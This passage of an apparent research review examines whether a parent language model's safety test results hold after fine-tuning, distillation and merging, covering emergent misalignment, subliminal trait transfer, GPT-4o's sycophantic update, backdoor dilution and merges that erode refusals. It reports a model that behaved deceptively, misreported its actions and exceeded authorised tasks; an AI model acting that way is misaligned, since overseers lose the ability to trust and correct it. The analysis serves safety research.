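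Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment results from overtraining and can be avoided, but they found the safe checkpoints by testing each one for misalignment. A developer who tested only for coding skill would have no reason to prefer step 8 to step 40.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on the effect itself. Its experiments did produce misalignment, but the result was very sensitive to minor features of the training data. A handful of good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour as the data changed. The paper suggests that some of what researchers measure may be an artefact of their datasets and tests. If so, the rates above are less trustworthy. But this offers little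 reassurance to anyone who wants to reuse a model, because something as minor as the length of the training answers might determine how it behaves.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think that fine-tuning strengthens a "bad character" already latent in the model, some that the model learns the intention implied by the data, and others that the training process itself is responsible. They have made more progress on how misalignment spreads. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advising, tutoring, criticising and summarising). Misalignment spread more readily to other subjects than to other tasks. A model that has learned to give bad medical advice is therefore more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a misleading medical summary.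 Training on good examples from almost any of the twelve combinations brought misalignment back close to zero.

Some of a model's behavior after fine-tuning can also be predicted from the original model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) were able to use a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how it would score on those questions afterward.

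### Misalignment from acceptable examples

In September 2026, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues showed in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* that keeping bad examples out of the training data is not enough to prevent misalignment. They fine-tuned four small open models, two from the Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, on about 1,000 questions with answers that were entirely appropriate in their own context. Another model then judged the fine-tuned models' answers to 1,000 test questions from a context in which the same behaviour would be wrong.

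| Training examples | Test questions | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Gender equality among people | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Privacy of app users | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Factual accounts of animals and soldiers taking risks | Physical safety, Qwen models | 6.3–6.9% | 17.0–18.3% |
| The same accounts of risk | Physical safety, Llama models | 20.9–25.8% | 27.2–31.4% |

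The effect was small for the Llama models on physical safety, at about six percentage points, but they had given many unsafe answers to begin with.

On three broader sets of questions, none of the fine-tuned models' misalignment rates rose by more than four points, so a developer who relied on broad tests would probably have approved all of them. Adding general safety examples to the training data, even 4,000 of them, did not reliably help. Adding fifty examples of good answers about privacy brought the privacy results back to their original level, but a developer has to know which context is affected before writing such examples.

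Bakman and colleagues attribute the result to the same kind of overlap as in the two-weight network. The original models represented the training and test questions in very similar ways, and fine-tuning shifted both sets of representations in much the same direction. When they reduced this overlap during training, misalignment fell substantially in most cases.

However, the researchers had made the overlap between the training examples and test questions unusually large. A language model wrote each question as a counterpart to a training example, with much the same structure and wording. Rewording the questions weakened the effect but didn't remove it. The researchers also looked for the effect using Dolly, an existing public set of training examples. They selected 391 examples in which the model has to pick from a list, such as which vehicle to avoid for fear of a flat tyre. Fine-tuning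 on these made the models more likely to pick between groups of people, such as which job applicants to avoid as unreliable. Fine-tuning on 391 random Dolly examples had a weaker effect. This test was more realistic, but the researchers had again chosen the examples to produce the effect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind happened by accident, when OpenAI retrained GPT-4o in April 2025 to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. The company tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them in one model.

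The final stage of the model's post-training is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

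The new version reached users on 24 and 25 April. Its replies were sycophantic, sacrificing good judgment to please users. They flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model before release generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. It also tried the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward signal also used. Similarly, Ariane 501's standby unit had the same fault as the active one. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it on the basis of the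 favourable results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Testing each adjustment separately was not enough because the adjustments interacted. Lewis and Speece give the same reason for testing modified hardware as if it were new. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance, but one of its conclusions afterward was that no launch is small.

OpenAI recovered quickly because it could restore an exact copy of the previous model, whereas few spacecraft teams could put back the exact component they had replaced three days earlier. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

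### How much usually carries over

Researchers and companies write about cases like these because something went wrong, whether accidentally or deliberately. Ordinary retraining usually has much less dramatic effects.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) used 12 public benchmarks to examine nearly 30 combinations of models and further training. It compared each model with its parent question by question and counted forgotten answers separately from newly learned ones, because an average score can hide both. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, then forgets ten of those answers and learns ten others, its score is still 70.

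They also corrected for guessing. If a test has $k$ options per question and a model gets a share $a$ right, they estimate the share it got right by luck as

$$\frac{1 - a}{k - 1}.$$

If a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, and scores 70% on questions with four options, it gets 10% of the questions right by luck. If its accuracy is still 70% after retraining, luck alone would turn about $0.1 \times 0.3 = 3\%$ of the questions from right to wrong. So if 10% of the questions went from right to wrong, the model forgot the answers to about 7% of them.

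Harmon and colleagues studied continued pretraining in the versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that specialise in code or mathematics. Forgetting was low to moderate across most kinds of knowledge, though significantly higher in the mathematics models. The specialised models also followed instructions less well. For example, a coding model asked who was president of the United States might answer and then start writing computer code. Instruction tuning, which teaches a base model to respond to requests, also caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly of culture and general knowledge, but improved the models' mathematics.

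That is far less forgetting than people expected from earlier research on sequential training. For factual knowledge and skills, then, the separability premise is roughly true of common training methods. Flaws can survive retraining too. The study also shows that models have an advantage over hardware, because a developer can ask the old and new models the same thousands of questions and see exactly which answers changed.

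The evidence about safeguards is scarcer and more mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by only 6.51% in one common type of model. Ten of the 12 open models they tested did not become consistently misaligned even after training on insecure code. But *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, by Bakman and colleagues, cites earlier work in which a few examples chosen to do harm easily erased a model's safeguards.

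The content of the examples matters, as the secure-code control showed, and so does their overlap with situations where the same behaviour would be wrong. The severity of the misalignment also depends on how aggressively the developer trains the model. Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to 3% of its usual value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. Earlier studies found that safeguards weaken more when developers deliberately overtrain a model, or when the new data is unlike anything in its previous training.

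The effects of retraining also depend on the model's size. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models forget less, but Schreiber and Goldstein found that they are more prone to emergent misalignment. A developer who retrains a very large model can reasonably expect it to keep most of what it knew, but has much weaker grounds for expecting it to behave as well as it did before.

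## What a model keeps from its parent after further training

A developer who retrains a model can't simply reuse its parent's test results, because the new weights didn't produce them. The parent's faults may remain, though. In Lewis and Speece's collection, several spacecraft inherited a flaw along with the flight software that contained it, and neural networks can inherit flaws too. A sceptic about reuse could argue that a retrained model keeps its parent's faults without its parent's assurances.

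### Why a fault can survive

Training changes a model's behaviour only where the examples shift the weights in a way that affects it. In the two-weight network described earlier, training on (2, 1) left the output for (1, −2) at −1, so if that output was wrong before, it is still wrong. The size of a step also depends on the model's error, so examples that the model already gets right hardly change it.

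Suppose a base model invents court cases when people ask it about the law, and a hospital that doesn't know this fine-tunes it on 5,000 medical notes. The notes contain no requests for court cases, so the training never penalises an invented one. Fine-tuning might still reduce the fault if the network represents legal and medical references in similar ways, but the hospital has no reason to count on that. It also won't know to add examples that correct the fault.

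Researchers saw defects pass from parent models in image classifiers before language models became the usual subject. *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a developer who takes a public model that recognises 1,000 kinds of object and fine-tunes it to recognise 200 kinds of bird. Because the bird dataset is small, fine-tuning barely changes the weights unrelated to birds. Images doctored to fool the public model will therefore probably fool the bird model too. Qi and colleagues built a tool that deletes the irrelevant weights before reuse, on average about 90% of the total. The resulting models inherited 57% fewer defects, so many of the defects must have depended on weights that the new task needed.

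Behaviours deliberately planted in a model can also persist through later training, according to earlier work reviewed in *Subliminal Corruption* (Vir and Bhatnagar, 2025).

### Subliminal learning

Distillation looks like a safer way to reuse a model, because the developer can read every training example and throw out the bad ones.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that filtering a model's outputs may not stop another model trained on them from picking up its traits. They told a language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with an animal, such as the cat, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They removed any reference to the animal from its answers, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student was more likely to name the cat. The researchers called this effect subliminal learning. As Askin and colleagues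 recount, students also became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher.

The two-weight network shows how this can happen. The teacher and the student both start with weights of 1 and 1. The teacher is then trained to output 5 for the input (2, 1), which is the trait in this example, and its weights move to 1.8 and 1.4. The student is trained only to match the teacher on (1, 0), where the teacher outputs 1.8 and the student outputs 1. One step of size 0.1 moves the student's first weight to 1.16. This raises its output for (2, 1) from 3 to 3.32, which is closer to the trait, even though it was never trained on that input.

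More generally, let $d$ be the change in the teacher's weights since the shared starting point. The student's first step on an input $x$ changes its weights by $2\eta\,(d \cdot x)\,x$. The part of this change that lies in the teacher's direction is proportional to

$$(d \cdot x)^2,$$

which can't be negative. Whatever input the developer picks, the step either does nothing or moves the student the way the teacher went. Cloud and colleagues' analysis reached a similar conclusion for larger networks under certain conditions.

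The argument depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. A student that starts instead with weights of 2.5 and −1 outputs 4 for (2, 1) and 2.5 for (1, 0). If it takes the same step towards the teacher's output of 1.8 for (1, 0), its first weight falls to 2.36 and its output for (2, 1) falls to 3.72, which moves it away from the trait.

### How closely teacher and student must match

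Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (August 2026) argued that transfer requires the same starting weights. On this account, a preference slightly shifts the numbers the teacher produces, and training on those numbers passes the preference to the student only if the student's internal structure links the preference and the numbers in the same way.

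Two months later, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared start helps a great deal but is not necessary. They used small base models from the Pythia family, whose developers have published versions with different starting weights and different training-data orders, and compared them with models from another family, OLMo. Each student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured an animal, while control students trained on numbers from an ordinary model. The table gives the share of students that became more likely to name the animal than any control, and the typical increase among those students.

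| How the student differs from the teacher | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The percentages depend on which training settings the researchers tried, but the gap between the top row and the rest is large. If a company distils one model into another and both descend from the same base model, its case is probably closer to the top row than to the bottom one. A developer therefore needs to know the lineage of both models before distilling.

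Testing a teacher doesn't show how much it will pass on to its students. In some experiments, Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference by training them on documents. When the documents stated the preference in the first person, the teachers' preference became stronger, but their students picked up less of it.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) consider the effect fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, they attribute it to LoRA, the usual method of training a small adapter instead of all the weights. In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when they trained every weight. They couldn't produce it in Llama 3.1. Tang and colleagues did see it after training every weight, but in a model with only 160 million parameters, so differences in model size or training settings may explain the disagreement.

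The system prompt also made a large difference. Nief and colleagues trained student models on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's standard system prompt. When they tested one set of students with the same prompt, 50.4% of the answers mentioned wolves, compared with 8.9% before training. Without the prompt, the figure was 12.9%. This makes the effect a less reliable way to pass on traits, but it also means that a test for inherited faults could miss most of the problem if its system prompt differs from the one used in training.

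In 2026 Askin and colleagues extended the result to on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher only assigns a probability to each word. They tested models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using misaligned teachers and harmless questions. The students still became misaligned, more strongly than when they trained on the teacher's answers and about as strongly as when they learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible word at each point in those answers. A developer who filtered the training text would find nothing to remove, because the student wrote it.

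The researchers also changed the questions while keeping the same teacher, which let them separate the effects of the two. The questions affected how misaligned the student became, but the teacher determined which kinds of task the misalignment appeared in. Askin and colleagues conclude that safe distillation depends on the teacher's alignment as well as the data. However, their students and teachers all came from the same aligned model, which is the condition most favourable to transfer.

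### Structure that was already there

Retraining may also bring out something the parent contained but never showed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, July 2026) tested one explanation of emergent misalignment, which is that the model already represents what kind of person is speaking, and that training on narrow bad advice only shifts which kind it imitates.

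Nadaf studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen assistant model before any harmful fine-tuning. Each of its layers represents a piece of text as a list of 5,120 numbers, and a "direction" is a fixed pattern of change in that list. Nadaf ran the same answer through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, any difference in its numbers came from the prompt's description of the speaker. This procedure gave a small set of directions for each of four unrelated subjects. The four sets overlapped by 51%, compared with less than 0.1% for random sets.

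The interventions were more striking:

- Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7% of the model's answers to broader questions misaligned.
- With the shared directions blocked throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%.
- With an equal number of random directions blocked, it was 27.5%.
- Adding the shared directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, raised the rate from zero to as much as 45.4%. Adding a random direction of the same strength had no effect.

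Blocking the directions after a model had become misaligned removed only about a third of the misalignment, so stopping the tendency from forming is much easier than suppressing it later. Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the tendency out of the weights after training, and none worked.

The model's failure to learn the bad advice it was training on with the directions blocked seriously complicates these results. The intervention may have removed its capacity to play a bad character, or perhaps any character, rather than something specific to misalignment. All the measurements come from one model. Because that model was already a finished assistant, they don't show whether the structure arose in pretraining or post-training.

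It is debatable whether such a structure is a fault. A model that couldn't represent reckless people would be poor at writing fiction and perhaps at recognising bad advice. An engineer might call the structure a hazard rather than a defect, like a full fuel tank. But the original model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts, so its service record would not have revealed the hazard, and a developer who fine-tunes the model inherits the hazard without knowing.

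Subliminal traits may similarly depend on a single direction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that removing one direction from the teacher while it generated the training data prevented nearly all of the transfer.

### Faults that later training introduces

Some faults don't come from the base model. A remark such as "I think the answer is C" can lead a chat assistant to give up a correct answer. To investigate where this weakness comes from, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues tested base models from five families, and the assistants made from them, with seven kinds of misleading cue (*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, July 2026). A model "flips" if it answers a multiple-choice question correctly without the cue but switches to the wrong answer the cue suggests.

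Four of the five base models almost never flipped. Llama's base model flipped 11 times, and its assistant about 5,950 times. OLMo-2's developers had published a checkpoint from each stage of post-training, so Gupta and colleagues could also track the change across stages for that family. On questions the model could answer without a cue, the flip rate rose from 5.3% for the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, in which a model learns from example answers.

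This is good evidence that a model can have a fault its parent lacks. A developer who tested the base model instead of the product would have seen almost none of the problem. However, the experiment only covered single-letter answers without reasoning, and only one model family showed when the change occurred.

After the weakness appeared in OLMo-2, the internal directions associated with flipping remained very similar through two more stages of post-training. A developer who starts from the finished assistant would therefore inherit a fault that a developer starting from the base model might avoid.

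Qwen was the exception, with its base model flipping 5,580 times, more than its assistant. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen's developers had used earlier assistant models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. The base model might have picked up the weakness from those assistants through the data, though the study couldn't test this.

Later training can also remove a fault if the developer targets it. Vir and Bhatnagar cite a 2023 study by Wei and colleagues that reduced sycophancy by fine-tuning on simple artificial examples, in which users gave opinions about true and false claims. Askin and colleagues' repairs needed even less targeting, since good examples of almost any kind worked. Fine-tuning on birds left the image classifiers' defects in place because the bird pictures were unrelated to them.

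Developers should still be careful about calling such a fault fixed. After one of Nadaf's attempts to edit the tendency out of the weights, a certain prompt could still make misaligned answers more likely. A test without that prompt would have overstated the edit's success.

### Relatives that fail together

Models that inherit the same fault can fail on the same input, as Ariane 501's two identical units did. For example, a company might use one model to write code and another to review it, treating the review as an independent check. If both descend from the same base model, the reviewer may miss the mistakes the writer tends to make.

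*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher for pairs from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, so better models don't necessarily make better checks on each other. But models with the same architecture don't always share weights, so the finding is only suggestive evidence about descendants of one base model.

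Even models from competing companies make strongly correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.771, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

This makes a second or third opinion much less useful. If $n$ forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation $r$, the variance of their average error, relative to that of one forecaster, is

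$$\frac{1 + (n - 1)\,r}{n}.$$

Averaging three forecasters removes two-thirds of the variance if they are independent, but only about 15% if they are correlated at $r = 0.771$. Averaging descendants of the same base model might remove even less, but these figures come from three separate developers, so they don't measure how much less.

A developer can measure how often a particular pair of models makes the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer every question five times and compares each answer from one model with each answer from the other, which gives 25 pairings per question. Of the pairings in which at least one answer is wrong, it calculates the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. Suppose one model gives the wrong answer B three times out of five, the other gives it four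 times, and both are otherwise right. They agree on B in 3 × 4 = 12 pairings and are both right in 2 × 1 = 2. That leaves 23 pairings with at least one wrong answer, so the result is 12 out of 23, or 52%.

An advantage of shared faults is that when someone finds one in a descendant, the developers of all its relatives can test for it too, provided someone has recorded the lineage. Recording it is harder for a merged model, which can inherit faults from several parents.

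### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September after internal safety tests, reportedly keeping the base model for further training. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

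If the report is right, that choice assumes either that the fault arose in post-training or that new post-training can remove it. Gupta and colleagues' results show that this is reasonable, since a serious fault can be nearly absent from a base model and appear in the first stage of training afterwards. OpenAI's account of Astra is also consistent with the assumption. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to slacken on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI faced a trade-off between persistence and the risk of unauthorised actions. Training that rewards a model for persisting may also teach it to persist without permission, and a different round of training could balance the two better.

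But the base model might contain structure like the one Nadaf found, which would make the same behaviour easy to relearn. Or the base model may be sound, and the fault may lie in the post-training data or reward signals. Going back to the base model would then help only if OpenAI also changed those, just as going back to an original drawing doesn't help an engineer who repeats the same bad modification.

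Testing the base model wouldn't easily show whether it is the source of the fault. A base model continues text and doesn't yet carry out tasks for a user, so it has little opportunity to exceed its authority or misreport its work. OpenAI could learn more by giving copies of the base model different post-training and comparing the results. If the fault appeared regardless of the data and rewards, the base model would be the likely source.

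A shared product name doesn't establish that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra share weights or a base model. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, was more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Without evidence of shared weights or a shared base model, this finding doesn't show that GPT-6.1 Astra inherited a fault from it.

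### Are faults inherited more reliably than assurances?

A simple calculation partly supports the sceptic. Suppose retraining has a 1% chance of changing the model's behaviour in any given situation, independently of the others. A fault in one situation then has a 99% chance of surviving. An assurance that the model behaves well in each of 100 situations survives only if none of them changes, which has a probability of $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

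However, the result depends on how many failures the assurance allows. If it allows up to five in the 100 situations, and the parent had none, it has a better than 99.9% chance of still holding after further training, which makes it slightly more likely to persist than the fault. This fits Harmon and colleagues' finding that common forms of retraining preserve most of a model's knowledge. Average performance usually carries over well, but a guarantee that a model will never do something is easily broken. Safety assurances are often closer to such guarantees, and a single exception can matter a great deal.

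The calculation also assumes that retraining is equally likely to change everything, but developers train against the faults they know about, and that often works. Distillation can also pass on good behaviour. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, an aligned teacher restored a misaligned student's alignment.

The sceptic's claim therefore holds when comparing a fault that nobody has trained against with a guarantee that allows no exceptions. It fails as a general rule about retrained models, because they can lose old faults and acquire new ones. A developer can best use the parent's known faults as a list of tests to run on the child, since the parent's record can't show which faults retraining has removed.

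## Whether test results for parent models hold for a merged model

If two models have each passed the same safety tests, their average may still fail them, because the tests ran on different weights. Inferring that the merged model will pass requires separability to hold for both parents at once, meaning that each parent's change must have the same effect when the other's is present. Test results from two parents therefore don't necessarily give a developer twice as much evidence as results from one parent give someone who fine-tunes a single model.

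### The arithmetic

The usual method needs a base model and two or more fine-tuned versions of it:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from each parent's weights. The result is that parent's change, often called its task vector.
2. Multiply each change by a scaling factor.
3. Add the scaled changes to the base model's weights.

If $\theta_i$ stands for the weights of parent $i$ and $\lambda_i$ for its scaling factor, then

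$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

With two parents and a factor of ½ for each, this is a plain average. Other methods edit the changes before adding them. TIES drops the smallest changes and, where the parents move a weight in opposite directions, keeps only the changes in one direction. DARE drops a random selection and enlarges the rest to compensate. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Skills Meet Safety* that merging needs no training data or training steps, and that public repositories hold tens of thousands of merges.

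### Two parents within a limit, and a merge outside it

The earlier network with two weights in a chain outputs $a \times b$ for an input of 1. The base model has weights (1, 1). One developer fine-tunes it to (3, 1) and another to (1, 3), so each parent outputs 3. Both parents pass a safety rule that the output must not exceed 3.5.

The parents differ from the base by (2, 0) and (0, 2). Adding half of each difference to the base gives (2, 2), and the merged network outputs 4, which breaks the rule.

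The parents had changed different weights, so a developer who compared the changes would have found no conflict. But the network multiplies its weights, so the effect of one change depends on the other. If it added them, both parents and the merged model would output 4. The layers of a large network also feed into one another, so a change in an early layer can alter what a change in a later layer does.

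The example proves that a merge can break a limit that both its parents meet. It can't show how often this happens in large networks, and it probably exaggerates the effect, because fine-tuning seldom triples a weight. If each parent raises one weight by $d$, the parents output $1 + d$ and the merge outputs

$$\left(1 + \tfrac{d}{2}\right)^2 = 1 + d + \tfrac{d^2}{4}.$$

The merge exceeds its parents by 1 when $d = 2$, but by only 0.01 when $d = 0.2$. A merge is much more predictable when its parents stay close to their base.

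### Why the parents usually share a base

Parents whose weights are far apart may not merge into a working model. The networks with weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the same output for every input, but their average, (0, 0), always outputs 0. Large networks trained from different random starting weights can have a similar problem. One may have a neuron that responds to fur in the position where the other has one that responds to wheels, and the average of the two may not respond usefully to either.

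Researchers measure this with the loss barrier. They move in a straight line from one network's weights, $A$, to the other's, $B$, and compute the loss of the mixtures along the way. The barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of the two ends:

$$\max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} L\big((1-\lambda)A + \lambda B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(A) + L(B)\big).$$

For (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with a desired output of 1, the squared error is 0 at both ends and 1 halfway between them, so the barrier is 1. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. This definition goes back to *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019).

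*Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) reviews earlier work on large image classifiers which found that sharing the early part of training can be enough to connect two networks. Two fine-tunes of one base model share far more training than that. But a common base isn't strictly necessary. *BUMP* (2026) describes a 2023 result in which researchers reordered one network's neurons to match another's and found no barrier between the two. No one fully understands why the straight line between two networks is sometimes safe, and *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (Singh, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) called the core reasons "far from clear".

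In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) merged two DeepSeek models, V3-0324 and R1, with 671 billion parameters each. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. They tried many proportions, and none of the merged models was broken. General reasoning ability tended to improve smoothly as R1's share rose, but one behaviour changed abruptly. Merged models usually ended their reasoning with the marker R1 had learned to use if R1's share was at least 50.4%, and generally didn't if it was lower.

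A low barrier can't rule out such a switch. *Model Merging* explains that a barrier of zero means no mixture on the line has a higher loss than the parents' average. But loss is an average over many examples, so a low barrier suggests only that the merge will be about as capable as its parents overall. A particular behaviour, including a safeguard, could still appear or vanish between two almost identical mixtures.

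### One unsafe parent

In 2024 Hammoud and colleagues showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the merged model unsafe. Ma and colleagues have since tested 120 merges. They started from three models that had some safety training, and added the weight changes from either a mathematics fine-tune or an "uncensored" model that no longer refuses harmful requests. They used four merging methods and five scaling factors, and gave each merged model 400 harmful requests. A response counted as harmful only if two separate classifiers both labelled it harmful.

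| Starting model | Harmful responses before merging | With the uncensored parent | With the mathematics parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | Up to 61% | Below 20%, at lowest 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | Up to 54% | Below 17%, at lowest 7% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 51–65% | 51–65% |

The choice of method made little difference, at most 3.5 percentage points. The highest figures for Qwen and Llama are weaker evidence about merging than they seem, because the harm rose with the scaling factor, which went up to 1. At a factor of 1, the whole of an uncensored model's change is added to its base, which recreates the uncensored model. Ma and colleagues traced the apparent benefit of the mathematics parent mostly to how the classifiers scored requests for copyrighted text.

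The Mistral result is more worrying because a parent trained only on mathematics did about as much damage as the uncensored one. Ma and colleagues think Mistral's alignment was weak enough for any merge to erode it. If so, a developer can't judge the risk from the added parent alone. Tests with fixed requests may also understate the risk, because Qwen and Llama merges that had looked equally safe differed sharply under attacks that adapted to the model.

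Merging can also damage a safety skill when both parents were trained for safety. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a small Gemma model to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harm, and another to refuse manipulative requests. The first graded 77.0% of the medical requests correctly, and the second refused 88.0% of the manipulative ones. Merging the two in four different ways produced models that still refused 81–85% of the manipulative requests but graded at most 12.9% of the medical requests correctly, which is worse than guessing.

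The two changes pointed in almost unrelated directions, so comparing them would not have warned a developer of the collapse. Choudhary and colleagues attribute it mainly to the difference in the sizes of the changes. The refusal model had trained on about 29 times as many examples, and its change was four to five times larger in every layer. When the researchers trained both models on the same amount of data, the merged models from three of the methods still graded no more than 10.5% correctly. The model from the fourth method improved to 20.0%, but its refusal rate fell to 29.2%. The size difference therefore seems to explain only part of the collapse. The study covers only one pair of models with a billion parameters each, so it can't show how common this kind of collapse is.

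### When averaging weakens a fault

Averaging can also dilute a fault that only one parent has. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, studied models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model give an answer of the attacker's choice. The trigger might be a few rare words in a film review being classified as positive or negative. In their main experiment, the triggers worked 95.0% of the time on average. Averaging each compromised model with one clean model reduced this to between 35% and 66%, depending on the trigger. Averaging a clean model with five models that had different triggers reduced it to 23.1%. A clean model gives the attacker's answer to 18.4% of these inputs by mistake, so 23.1% is close to the best possible result. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93%.

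Merging the five compromised models could remove their faults because the faults were different. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, tested what happens when the parents share a fault. They used adapters fine-tuned on bad medical advice or risky financial advice, both of which cause emergent misalignment on unrelated questions. They merged these adapters with each other or with a harmless adapter.

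| Model | Other parent | Misalignment kept at a 10% share of the other parent | 25% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Also misaligned | 89% | 84% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Harmless | 78% | 51% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Also misaligned | 92% | 86% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless | 77% | 30% | 5% | 1% |

Here, 100% means that the merged model misbehaves as often as the weighted average of its parents if both are misaligned, or as often as the original misaligned model if the other parent is harmless. Merging in a 40% share of the harmless adapter left only 5–10% of the misalignment, rather than the 60% expected if behaviour followed the proportions.

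Merging removed less of the narrower fault. At that 40% share, the Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad answers to medical questions. A developer who tested only general questions might approve a model that still gives dangerous medical advice. Zhou and Rodolà had scaled the partner's change to match the misaligned model's change in size. Without that scaling, one strongly aligned partner removed both faults at a 10% share.

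Merging can also dilute good behaviour. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged each of two assistant models with its own base model, which had no comparable training in avoiding toxic text. The assistants' scores on a toxicity test got worse and settled near the base models' level. Merging with earlier weights helps when those weights were safer. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) found that averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning recovered some of the safety lost during fine-tuning.

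### Whether merging creates new faults

The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a merged model may show unsafe behaviour that none of its parents had. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes how an attacker can cause this by altering the parent models so that their safeguards fail after merging.

There is less evidence that merged models gain harmful abilities by accident. Choudhary and colleagues' merges lost a useful ability, which is a different problem. Zhou and Rodolà also looked for new abilities in merges of models that answer questions about another model's internal activity. A model trained on two tasks together succeeded 23.7% of the time at extracting a secret word that the other model was hiding. Models trained on only one of the tasks succeeded at most 9.5% of the time, and merges of those models 6.2–12.6% of the time, so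 merging didn't match joint training. This is one ability in one kind of model, but it counts against the idea that merges readily acquire abilities their parents lack. A developer has more reason to worry about lost safeguards.

### Spacecraft with several inherited units

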